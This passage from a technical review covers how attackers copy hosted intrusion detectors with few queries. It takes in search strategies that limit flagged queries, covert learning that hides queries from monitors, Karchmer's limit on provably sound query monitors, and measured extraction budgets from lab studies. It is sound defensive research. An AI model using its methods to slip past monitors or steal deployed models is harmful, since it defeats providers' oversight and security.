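If the operator tolerates one flagged query and acts on the second, the attacker can use the first to narrow the range. They try 14, then 27, 39, 50, 60 and so on. The jumps shrink by one each time because every query leaves one fewer for the one-by-one search after the first flag. If 14 passes and the detector flags 27, the threshold is between 15 and 27, and the attacker tries each value from 15 up to 26. That makes 2 + 12 = 14 queries at most. This is the egg-drop puzzle, in which someone with two eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

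In general, each possible threshold must produce a different sequence of answers. There are 1 + q + C(q,2) + … + C(q,k) sequences of q answers with at most k flags, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from q. The smallest q for which this sum covers all the possibilities is the number of queries needed:

| Flagged queries allowed | Queries needed, 100 steps | Queries needed, 10,000 steps |
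|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 141 |
| 3 | 9 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 | 18 |
| No limit | 7 | 14 |

So a defender who acts on flagged queries raises the total number the attacker needs, and a rate limit then delays the attacker for longer. Copying a flat boundary over 40 features takes around 40 such searches. With 10,000 steps per feature, the attacker needs 560 queries if flags have no consequences, 5,640 if each search can raise at most two flags, and 400,000 if each can raise at most one. At 1,000 queries a day, these take less than a day, six days and 400 days respectively.

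The table also shows that the advantage disappears quickly as the attacker is allowed more flagged queries. At 100 steps, an attacker allowed five flagged queries needs seven queries in total, the same as with no limit. If the provider suspends each account at its first flagged query, an attacker can achieve this with five accounts, unless the provider links them.

A strict allowance is also hard to impose on a service whose purpose is to find attacks. A customer who sends 1,000 ordinary flows a day, 1% of which the detector flags, would use up an allowance of two flags in less than a day. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert defenders. That seems right for a small customer, but a large one could cause that many false alarms with ordinary traffic.

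### Theories of one-sided cost

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting flagged queries separately from total queries. Some of the evasion attacks they designed to reduce flagged queries greatly increased total queries. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), such stealthy attacks made millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. These figures are for evasion and don't carry over to copying, but the trade-off goes in the same direction as in the table.

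The closest general theory is in *Auditing* (2013), which studies active learning when how much a query counts against the learner depends on the label it returns. An ordinary active learner choosing among M candidate models needs at least log₂(M) two-class labels. This minimum covers all labels, so the number that count against the learner can be smaller. In the threshold example, the attacker needs at least seven labels, since log₂(101) is about 6.7, but can find the threshold with at most one flagged query.

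The paper also gives a greedy rule for two-class problems, in which the attacker chooses the query that eliminates the most candidates per unit of cost, assuming the less helpful answer. The rule's total cost is within a factor of about ln(M) of the lowest possible. Suppose a flagged query costs ten units and an unflagged one costs one. Binary search over the 100 steps can then cost about 60 units, while the search that starts at 14 costs at most 32. The best possible strategy costs 31, so with these query costs an attacker should expect about two flags.

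"Apple tasting" is an older model of one-sided feedback, named for an inspector who finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) define it as a setting in which a learner sees the true label only when it predicts "1", and they credit Helmbold and co-authors with first studying it in 2000. If some rule in the learner's class is always right, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds can stay constant, grow like √T or grow like T. The √T case doesn't occur with full feedback.

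This setting fits the operator better than the attacker. The attacker gets an answer to every query, but an operator who investigates only flagged flows never learns whether the others were malicious. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order of the examples, which is closer to querying, but the learner still gets no feedback after predicting "0".

Evading a detector can be easier than copying it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's work to classifiers for which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The method searches for an unflagged input close to the intruder's intended attack without estimating the full boundary, which is generally hard. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*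 (2017) describes the number of queries needed as polynomial in the number of features and the level of approximation.

Convexity can also reduce the number of flagged queries. If the flagged region is convex and the detector has flagged two inputs, the attacker knows it would flag every input on the line segment between them and doesn't need to query those. But the polynomial bound counts flagged and unflagged queries equally, so it doesn't show how many flagged queries an evader would need.

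### Can a query monitor be provably sound?

Besides watching for flagged queries, a provider might recognise extraction from the pattern of a client's queries. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asks whether any such monitoring can come with a guarantee. He uses "observational defence" to mean, roughly, one that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. The defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Achieving only one of these properties is easy, since a defence that blocks nobody is complete and one that blocks everybody is sound.

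There is a simple argument, with one weak point, that a monitor with both properties would give real security. The monitor would force every client to send queries that look like ordinary random inputs. If the model belongs to a class that is hard to learn from random examples, no client could then copy it efficiently. The weak point is that a client might send queries that look random to every efficient test but contain a structure only the client knows.

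#### Covert learning

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, showed how to construct such queries. Their motivating example is a biologist who wants to be the only person to learn anything from experiments that everyone in the lab can see. They point out that the method would also get around query monitors.

In covert learning, an observer sees every query and every answer. The definition has two requirements:

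- Completeness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a model whose error is within ε of the best in its chosen class.
- Privacy: an efficient program called a simulator, which has only random labelled examples, can produce fake records of queries and answers that no efficient test can tell from the real ones.

If the simulator exists, an efficient observer can learn no more from the real record than from some random examples. Covert learning is therefore meaningful only for models that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

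The construction hides each query behind a mask. For example, suppose a target has four yes/no features and flags an input when exactly one of features 1 and 3 is on. This is a parity function, which checks whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. The attacker wants to query the input 1000, in which only feature 1 is on, to find out whether feature 1 matters.

They first get labels for some random inputs, including 0110 and 1101, both of which the target flags. They secretly pick these two and add them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, to get 1011. Then they flip an occasional bit at random, here the last one, to get the mask 1010. They add the mask to 1000 and send the result, 0010.

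The target flags the query, so its label is 1. For a parity function, the label of a sum is the sum of the labels. The two examples' labels add up to 0, so the attacker concludes that the label of 1000 is 1 + 0 = 1 and that feature 1 matters. If the random flip had hit feature 3, this conclusion would have been wrong, so flips have to be rare.

An observer of this toy case could try every combination of examples. For long inputs, telling masked queries from random ones means solving a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN. The solver has to find a secret string s of d bits from samples of the form

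(X, ⟨s, X⟩ + E)

where X is a random string, ⟨s, X⟩ is the parity of X at the positions where s has a 1, and E flips the result with probability θ. Without the noise, about d samples and school algebra are enough. With it, cryptographers assume that the problem is hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual version: no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once d is large.

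Decision trees are not parities, so the attacker can't unmask answers one at a time. Canetti and Karchmer instead combine many answers to find which parities correlate with the tree's output. The noise in the masks weakens each correlation. If it flips 10% of the bits, a parity over k features keeps a fraction 0.8ᵏ of its correlation, which is about a third for five features and 1/70,000 for 50. So the method finds only parities over few of the n features, on the order of log n. These parities are enough to build a copy nearly as accurate as the best polynomial-size decision tree.

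#### The theorem

Karchmer derives a limit on monitors from this. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for a model computable by a polynomial-size decision tree can be sound while meeting a basic form of completeness.

The proof relies mainly on the LPN assumption, which rules out any test that tells masked queries from random ones. A monitor that let benign clients through but stopped covert learners would be such a test. So a monitor that blocks 1% of benign clients can block at most negligibly more than 1% of covert learners. The attacker doesn't have to know what the monitor looks for or adapt to its reactions.

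Counting flagged queries doesn't reveal a covert learner under these conditions either. Canetti and Karchmer's observer sees both the queries and the answers, so the learner must trigger flags about as often as a benign client who sends random inputs.

### Whether the assumption survived 2026

The decision-tree result needs a stronger assumption than ordinary LPN: the problem must stay hard even for algorithms that take subexponential time, such as 2^(n^c) for some constant c below 1. In October, OpenAI refuted a similar assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. Anthropic followed with its own proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time for 3-SAT as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), apart from a polynomial factor.

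That exponent is only slightly smaller than n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that it is still n^(1−o(1)), so the new algorithms don't refute hypotheses that rule out only 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for constant ε.

More than twenty years ago, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave a "slightly sub-exponential" algorithm for learning parity with noise (LPN) in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Its running time is 2^O(n/log n), which is faster than the new bound for 3-SAT. Even a perfect translation of LPN into 3-SAT, with no extra variables, would therefore give a slower attack than the one cryptographers already allow for.

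Other results from 2026 concern relatives of LPN. Learning with errors, or LWE, replaces the bits with larger numbers and underlies the new quantum-resistant encryption standards:

- Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves some forms of it in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), which is again barely below exponential.
- Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a document that ChatGPT wrote at his prompting, carries the 3-SAT technique over to LWE under explicit conditions and disclaims any practical attack.
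- Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind LWE, on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a theoretical quantum attack on two encryption standards and that the other three support the security of such systems. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes the computing power required as "galactic".

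LPN is also the problem of decoding a random error-correcting code, so attacks on code-based encryption may be relevant. *Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers now estimate that recovering a key in that scheme takes less computation than its claimed security level implies, though no practical attack exists. A McEliece key hides a specially structured code, while LPN has no such structure to recover.

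None of these results breaks LPN, so the assumption probably still holds. But the public record is incomplete. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI companies have privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption.

If LPN were broken, Karchmer's theorem would lose the assumption it rests on, but it wouldn't follow that any monitor is sound. A learner can also hide what it is learning without relying on LPN. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) includes a non-quantum example in which the learner narrows down a parity with public random examples, then identifies it with a few private queries that return approximate averages. The observer can't identify the parity because it never sees the private answers. To use this method against a hosted detector, an attacker would need a second source of information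 about the target that the provider doesn't watch, which seems hard to get.

### How much the theorem rules out

A provider of intrusion detection still has good reason to use monitors. Canetti and Karchmer's masked queries look like uniformly random strings, so they blend in only if benign queries do too. Real flows don't, so a monitor could reject a stream of impossible flows without affecting honest customers.

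Karchmer extends covert learning to "concise" product distributions, in which each feature varies independently of the others, but only for models that depend on a logarithmic number of features. For 40 features, log₂(40) is about five. The features of real flows aren't independent, since more packets usually mean more bytes, so this extension doesn't cover them either. A sound monitor of real traffic may therefore still be possible, but the gap in the theorem doesn't show that one exists.

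The theorem's guarantees are also asymptotic. The attacker needs at most a polynomial number of queries, which could be thousands or billions, and the theorem doesn't give the detector size at which masking becomes secure. A rate limit works on a covert learner as well as on anyone else because it doesn't depend on recognising the queries.

Narrower limits may matter more in practice. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study monitors that compare new queries with past ones. They derive upper bounds on the detection rate and describe how it trades off against the false-positive rate. The attackers they study try to evade a classifier rather than copy it, but a provider choosing an alarm threshold for extraction faces a similar trade-off.

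The theorem also does not cover defences that change the answers. *QUEEN* (2024) limits how many sensitive queries receive unaltered answers, and gives a bound on the copy's quality that depends on that number. Wang and colleagues' *Model Privacy* (2025) provides a general framework for weighing how much such changes hinder the attacker against how much they harm the service's users.

Canetti and Karchmer do consider an observer who alters answers. Their learner starts with some random examples known to be correct, and mixes test queries with the masked ones. The observer can't tell which are which, so it can't falsify the useful answers without risking a false answer to a test. If the learner detects one, it stops. For a provider, that counts as a success, since the attacker leaves without a copy. But a provider that can't tell masked queries from benign ones can't limit the false answers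 to attackers, so its honest customers get them too.

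## Laboratory experiments on general-purpose classifiers

Most of the mathematical results assume that the attacker knows what kind of model the target is. Experimenters usually study substitute training, a cruder method that works on any classifier, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's answers. No theorem gives the number of queries this takes in general, so researchers measure it by experiment.

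Nearly all of these experiments have the same design. The researchers train a target model themselves and put it behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. The attacking program sends a fixed number of queries and trains a surrogate on the answers. The researchers then compare the two models on held-out data. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) used 60% of a set of US census records to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for the test.

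Flow records are tables of numbers, so experiments on tabular data are the best guide to intrusion detectors, but few exist. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models. Of these, 47 cover attacks on image classifiers, and 38 of those use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten equally common classes, such as frogs and trucks.

### Retraining on labels alone

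Some of the most useful tabular results are ten years old. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know what happens to extraction when a service stops returning scores, which rules out equation solving. They tried three ways of spending the budget:

- send random vectors;
- search along lines for points close to the target's decision boundary;
- work in rounds, sending the points about which the current surrogate is least certain and then retraining it.

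With a budget of 1,000 queries and five rounds, the third method first sends 200 random vectors and trains a surrogate. In each of the other four rounds, it sends 200 points near the current surrogate's boundary and retrains.

Working in rounds was the best of the three methods for most model types. For two-class linear models, it took an average of 827 queries to produce a surrogate that agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs, about 20 times as many as equation solving needed. Support vector machines with curved boundaries took 2,050 queries for over 99% agreement. Logistic regression with several classes took 26,000 queries for over 99.9% agreement, 100 times as many as equation solving needed. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries for 99.16% agreement on held-out records, and choosing those queries worked hardly better than sending random ones. At 1,000 queries a day,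 copying the linear model would take less than a day and copying the neural network would take three and a half months.

The last two budgets are 100 times the number of parameters in the model, so they are upper limits. Fewer queries might have been enough for a slightly worse copy.

Random vectors worked because these models had at most 112 features and fairly simple boundaries. Random inputs fail on image classifiers. In *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) sent 100,000 images of random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The resulting surrogate agreed with the classifier on only 10.6% of real photographs, about the rate expected from guessing. The classifier had labelled most of the noise "frog", so the surrogate's training data contained few examples of other classes. An intrusion detector that labelled almost every random vector "benign"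 would cause the same problem.

Papernot and co-authors published an early way around this in 2017, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Their attacker starts with a few images like those the target was trained on, such as digits drawn by hand on a tablet. The attacker trains a rough surrogate, changes each image slightly in a direction that strongly affects the surrogate's output, has the target label the new images, and repeats. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), this kind of attack succeeds only on small data sets. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that the resulting copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks. But Papernot's team wanted to evade the target, and Tramèr and colleagues report that about 80% agreement between surrogate and target was enough for that. Images altered to fool the surrogate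 then had a high probability of fooling the target too.

### Real data from somewhere else

Copying a classifier is easiest when the attacker has plenty of data from the same source as the target's training set. In this setting, Jagielski and colleagues used 1,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned scores and got a surrogate with 91.39% fidelity. They also trained the surrogate on images they never sent to the classifier, so the query count understates how much data the attack used. They described their method, which was state of the art in 2020, as 16 times as query-efficient as existing ones.

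Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, drops the requirement for similar data. The attacker sends the target a sample from a large public collection of photographs, which need not relate to the target's task, and trains a surrogate on the scores that come back. A bird classifier given a photograph of a teapot still divides its confidence among species of bird, and the split reveals something about the shapes and colours it associates with each. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the data sets used for the original targets, which included birds, indoor scenes and diabetic eye disease.

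*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), by Atli and co-authors, found that the method requires the full list of scores and a surrogate already trained on other photographs. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture or even what its classes mean. After 100,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.6% accuracy, the surrogate reached 88.2% accuracy with scores but only 53.6% with labels alone.

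Unrelated data also requires more queries. Another attack, Copycat CNN, reached 94% accuracy with 3.4 million unrelated images and 90% with 269,000 related ones. Its creators concluded that random real images are enough for an effective attack. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, point out that the unrelated images had the advantage of far more queries, in this case about 13 times as many.

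Baltz and colleagues ran Knockoff Nets on tabular data, though with records from the same source as the target's. The targets used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, had a job, or had stayed in the same home for a year. Both target and surrogate were neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Fidelity was above 91% on all three tasks and close to 100% on the last. A second attack, which simply trained the surrogate on the returned scores, mostly kept fidelity above 85% on the income task.

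They then checked whether equally faithful copies are interchangeable. They made 5,000 variants of a surrogate at each setting by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its neurons. In the income task, even when they switched off no more than 3%, at least one variant disagreed with the reference model about 8% to 10% of people. Between 20% and 74% of people got a conflicting answer from at least one variant. That figure is less informative, because it can only rise as the researchers add variants, and an attacker is likely to rely on a single copy. The 10% is relevant to evasion because two attackers with equally faithful copies of a detector could disagree about one flow in ten, and at least one copy would be wrong about each of those flows.

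### Choosing which queries to send

An attacker with more data than queries has to decide what to send. Pal's team, who later published a version of their method under the name ActiveThief, used active learning for this. Their attacker has a pool of 100,000 public photographs. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack goes as follows:

1. Send 4,000 random photographs and set the answers aside to check the surrogate's progress.
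2. Send another 2,000 random photographs and train a first surrogate on the answers.
3. Run the surrogate on the rest of the pool, which uses no queries.
4. Use the surrogate's predictions to pick the 1,400 most useful photographs, send them, and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, after ten rounds.

The team compared several rules for step 4. One picks the photographs with the highest entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the surrogate's probability for class j. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 and a 99/1 prediction has 0.08. Another rule avoids near-duplicates by picking photographs whose predictions differ most from those of the photographs already sent. A third picks photographs that need only a tiny change to flip the surrogate's label. Combining the last two gave the best result in 13 of 20 image experiments.

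The benefit of choosing queries varied a lot. For a classifier of clothing pictures, 20,000 random queries gave 69.32% fidelity and 20,000 chosen ones gave 83.24%, almost as good as sending the whole pool. For CIFAR-10, choosing queries raised fidelity only from 71.38% to 73.47%, far short of the exponential savings that active-learning theory allows for flat boundaries. One likely reason is that the attacker can only choose among existing photographs, few of which may lie near the boundary.

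The paper's headline result, a 4.7-fold improvement in agreement (fidelity) on image tasks, is relative to random noise, and most of it comes from using photographs instead of noise. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was 10.6% with noise, 76.82% with 30,000 photographs picked at random, and 78.36% with the best rule for picking them.

Active learning may not help with very small query budgets either. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, it helped consistently only with about 10,000 queries or more. With 1,000, it sometimes made the copy worse, probably because the first surrogate was too poor to identify useful inputs.

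### Inventing the data

Data-free extraction uses no real inputs. The attacker trains a surrogate together with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The generator learns to produce images on which the surrogate's and target's outputs differ, and the surrogate then trains on the target's outputs for those images. MAZE and DFME, the first two methods of this kind, start with both networks untrained.

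To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the target's output would respond to small changes in an image. The attacker can't see this directly in a hosted target, so MAZE and DFME estimate it by sending slightly altered images and comparing the scores. Because of these extra queries, the two methods need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. DFME used 20 million to reach 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query, that many would cost $2,000, but sending them at 1,000 a day would take 55 years.

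Later methods avoid the estimate by training several surrogates and rewarding the generator for images on which they disagree. If three surrogates give "frog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they can't all match the target, so the target's answer will correct at least one of them. The attacker can measure the disagreement without querying the target, and needs only hard labels from it.

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, found that the surrogate's accuracy swings up and down with this approach because the generator keeps changing what it produces. In one run of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real photographs can't see these swings and so doesn't know when to stop.

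MetaDFME keeps a slowly changing base generator. In each round, it adapts a copy of the base for a few steps, uses the copy to make queries, and then moves the base slightly towards the copy. The surrogates also retrain on stored answers from earlier rounds, which uses no new queries. Accuracy became much steadier and was up to 10.3% higher than the earlier method's under the same conditions. The tests used four sets of small images, so they don't show how well a generator would imitate flow records.

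Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber needed far fewer queries. They reached 78.55% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels, using images produced by Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They call this attack data-free, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of real pictures, so it already contained most of the necessary knowledge. Using this method against an intrusion detector would require a comparable generator of network traffic.

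Generated data can also mislead the attacker about the quality of the copy. In one case, a surrogate trained on 1,000 generated images was 93% accurate on the attacker's generated test set but 66% accurate on real photographs.

### Budgets side by side

The table lists results for tabular data first, then for CIFAR-10. Percentages in the second column are the target's own accuracy. The figures for Jagielski's team, Knockoff Nets, DFME and MAZE come from a compilation by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber. The counterfactual result comes from the review by Oksuz and colleagues, who attribute it to Aïvodji and co-authors. The attacker in that experiment knew how each feature's values were distributed but had no real records.

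| Study | Target | Answers | Attacker's data | Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Linear, two classes | Labels | Invented vectors | 827 | – | over 99% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Curved-boundary SVM | Labels | Invented vectors | 2,050 | – | over 99% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic, several classes | Labels | Invented vectors | 26,000 | – | over 99.9% |
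| Tramèr and colleagues | Small neural network | Labels | Invented vectors | 108,200 | – | 99.16% |
| Aïvodji and co-authors | Income classifier | Counterfactuals | Feature distributions | 1,000 | – | about 93% |
| Baltz and colleagues | Neural network, income | Scores | Same source | 20% of records | – | mostly over 85% |
| Jagielski and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 95.75% | Scores | Same source | 1,000 | 90.63% | 91.39% |
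| Oliynyk and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 93.61% | Labels | Same source | 1,000 | 84.51% | 84.23% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 93.61% | Labels | Same source | 45,000 | 95.29% | 93.40% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 93.61% | Labels | Related photographs | 10,000 | 85.85% | 85.95% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 93.61% | Labels | Generated images | 10,000 | 78.51% | 78.55% |
| Pal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Labels | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | – | 64.20% |
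| Pal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Scores | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | – | 77.29% |
| Knockoff Nets, run by Atli's team | CIFAR-10, 94.60% | Scores | Unrelated photographs | 100,000 | 88.20% | – |
| Knockoff Nets, run by Atli's team | CIFAR-10, 94.60% | Labels | Unrelated photographs | 100,000 | 53.60% | – |
| DFME | CIFAR-10, 95.50% | Scores | None | 20 million | 88.10% | – |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10, 92.26% | Scores | None | 30 million | 89.85% | – |

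The budgets range from under a thousand queries to 30 million. Comparisons within a single study, where the researchers changed one thing at a time, give the best idea of why the budgets differ.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the classifier returns. Pal's team needed about 30,000 labels to match the result they got from 10,000 sets of scores. Richer answers, such as gradients, reduce the number further. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier that reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients or 1,000 labels.

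The attacker's data matters at least as much. With 5,000 labels and no active learning, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber got 88.54% fidelity using photographs from the same source as the target's, 82.24% using related ones and 69.52% using generated ones.

Pre-training the surrogate on other photographs can also greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In the same study, a pre-trained surrogate reached 81.31% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 50.39% and needed about 10,000 queries to catch up. Some of this gap may be due to the different architectures, and it had almost closed by 45,000 queries. Someone copying an intrusion detector may have no suitable pre-trained network, in which case they would need more queries than the low CIFAR-10 counts suggest.

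The effect of the target's complexity is harder to assess. For Tramèr's models, the number of queries grew with the number of parameters. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments, targets with 21 million parameters were slightly easier to copy than one with 5 million. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber argue that earlier work overstated how much the target's architecture matters, and that the difficulty of its task matters more. Pal's results are consistent with this. With the same network design, photographs and budget of 10,000 labels, the copies reached 95.80% fidelity for handwritten digits and 64.20% for CIFAR-10.

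### Copies miss the target's mistakes

According to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, earlier studies had overlooked the effect of the target's accuracy. More accurate targets are easier to copy, because surrogates learn a target's correct answers well but its errors poorly.

In one experiment, the target classified 93.61% of the test photographs correctly, and target and surrogate were both right on 92.15%. The surrogate therefore matched 98.4% of the target's correct answers. The two models agreed on 93.50% of all photographs (the surrogate's fidelity), so they gave the same wrong answer on 1.35%. Since the target was wrong on 6.39%, the surrogate reproduced only 21% of the target's mistakes. For two other targets, the surrogates reproduced 44% and 51%.

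They conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their own surrogates reached 91.95% fidelity to a target with 91.76% accuracy. Equation solving recovers the model itself, so it also copies the target's errors.

The surrogate in the worked example had an accuracy of 96.67%, three percentage points higher than its target's. Substitute training therefore tends to suit someone stealing a model better than someone planning to evade a detector, who needs a copy that reproduces the detector's errors.

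### How comparable the rows are

The table can't be used to rank methods, because most of its rows differ in several respects at once. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and sorted the attacks into 24 groups according to the attacker's data, the type of answer, and whether target and surrogate had the same architecture. They consider attacks comparable only within a group. The largest group had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the groups had none. In 29 of the papers, it was unclear whether the surrogate was pre-trained.

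The same method can give different results when another team runs it. DFME's accuracy after 20 million queries is 88.1% in the table, but Oksuz and colleagues report that a later team got 81.13% when it reproduced DFME as a baseline.

The review distinguishes the query budget that researchers allowed from the number of queries the attack needed, which few papers report. Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank extraction methods across papers. They recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries throughout the attack, and comparing methods by how many queries each needs to reach the same fidelity.

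*Attackers Can Do Better* has enough data for a rough curve of this kind. With labels only, photographs from the same source and no active learning, fidelity to the 93.61% target was:

- 82.50% after 1,000 queries
- 88.54% after 5,000
- 91.01% after 10,000
- 92.40% after 20,000
- 93.40% after 45,000

Disagreement fell from 17.5% to 6.6% as the number of queries grew 45-fold. At that rate, halving the disagreement takes about 15 times as many queries, and reaching 1% would take around 70 million. The last estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and the curve could flatten sooner if the remaining disagreements are mostly errors by the target.

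Jagielski and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect trouble at the high end. For deep networks with random weights, the number of examples that many common training methods need grows exponentially with depth, though this may not apply to trained networks, whose weights aren't random. They also built small networks that respond only in a tiny part of the input space. If each feature has 256 possible values, a network 15 neurons wide can require about a trillion queries. As with the detector that flags only one small region, a copy could lack that response entirely, and a fidelity test on ordinary traffic would be unlikely to show it.

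Fidelity of 90% is also a real achievement on CIFAR-10 but not on network traffic. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a surrogate that always gives the same answer scores about 10%, while the "always benign" copy of an intrusion detector scores 99%.

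## Laboratory experiments on intrusion and malware detectors

Only a few researchers have tried to copy network intrusion detectors, and they measured success in different ways. Experiments on malware detectors, which classify files instead of flows, are larger and better documented. They are a useful comparison because malware detectors also tend to return only a verdict, must keep false alarms rare, and face attackers who want to evade them.

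The 2018 survey *The Challenges in SDN/ML Based Network Security* judged that the methods of Tramèr's team needed too many probes to be practical against a protected network. Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of probes, usually by giving the attacker more data to start with.

### Preparing the surrogate in advance

The study closest to this subject is *FMSA* ("fast model stealing attack"), which Fan and colleagues published in 2023. Their attacker builds a copy from auxiliary knowledge and the target's answers, then uses the copy to plan evasion, because it can be tested without limit. The method relies on meta-learning, in which a model practises on many related tasks so that it needs few examples to learn a new one.

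Fan's team cites MAML, a standard form of meta-learning. *MACML*, a paper on detectors for the Internet of Things, describes MAML as finding starting parameters from which a few updates are enough. For each practice task i, with loss Lᵢ, the learner takes the current starting parameters θ and makes a trial update of size α:

θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

It then adjusts θ to minimize the total loss after the update, Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ). A starting point is therefore good if the model performs well after adapting from it.

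Suppose a model has one parameter, and the best values for two practice tasks are 4 and 8. If each update moves the parameter halfway to the best value, the ideal starting point is 6. If a new task's best value is 7, a model starting from 6 reaches 6.5 in one update, while a model starting from 0 needs four updates to get that close. In extraction, the practice tasks come from data the attacker already has, and the target's outputs define the new task.

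The benefit depends on how much the target resembles the practice tasks. According to *A systematic review of DoS and DDoS attack detection in cloud environments*, the most common failure of such detectors is that they don't generalise beyond their training data. A surrogate prepared on public traffic could have the same problem if its target was trained on one company's network.

Fan and colleagues also treat the number of queries as a cost to minimise during training. In general form, such an objective is

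disagreement with the target + λN

where N is the number of queries and λ sets the price of each one. With λ = 0.00001, another 1,000 queries are worthwhile only if they reduce the disagreement term by more than 0.01. This prices all queries equally. An attacker worried about the operator would want a second, higher price for flagged queries, as in the theories of one-sided cost.

On several public data sets, the surrogate reached 88.9% accuracy and 90.1% similarity to the target. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of MAZE, Knockoff Nets and a baseline called Noise at various query budgets, and concluded that their method needed fewer queries. An advantage over MAZE is unsurprising, since MAZE starts with no data and uses many queries to train its generator. The comparison also lacks a surrogate pre-trained on the same auxiliary data in the ordinary way, so it can't show how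 much of the gain came from meta-learning rather than the extra data. This matters because ordinary pre-training alone made a large difference in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

The 90.1% similarity figure doesn't show which flows the two models disagree on, and that affects how useful the surrogate is to an attacker. Suppose similarity is the share of test flows on which the models agree, and the target flags half of the test flows. If the surrogate errs only by passing flows that the target flags, it misses 19.8% of them, and an intruder who trusts it will sometimes get caught. If its only errors are flagging flows that the target passes, it is over-cautious but safe to use for planning an intrusion, because anything that gets past it also gets past the target.

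The abstract of *FMSA* adds that the attack succeeds even when protective measures limit the number of anomalous queries, but it doesn't define "anomalous" or give a monitor's detection rate or false-positive rate. Success under a cap is evidence that the attack needs few queries, which fits the paper's main result, but it is weak evidence about whether those queries would raise an alarm. Testing that would require running a monitor on both the attack queries and ordinary customers' traffic.

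### Copying a detector without its answers

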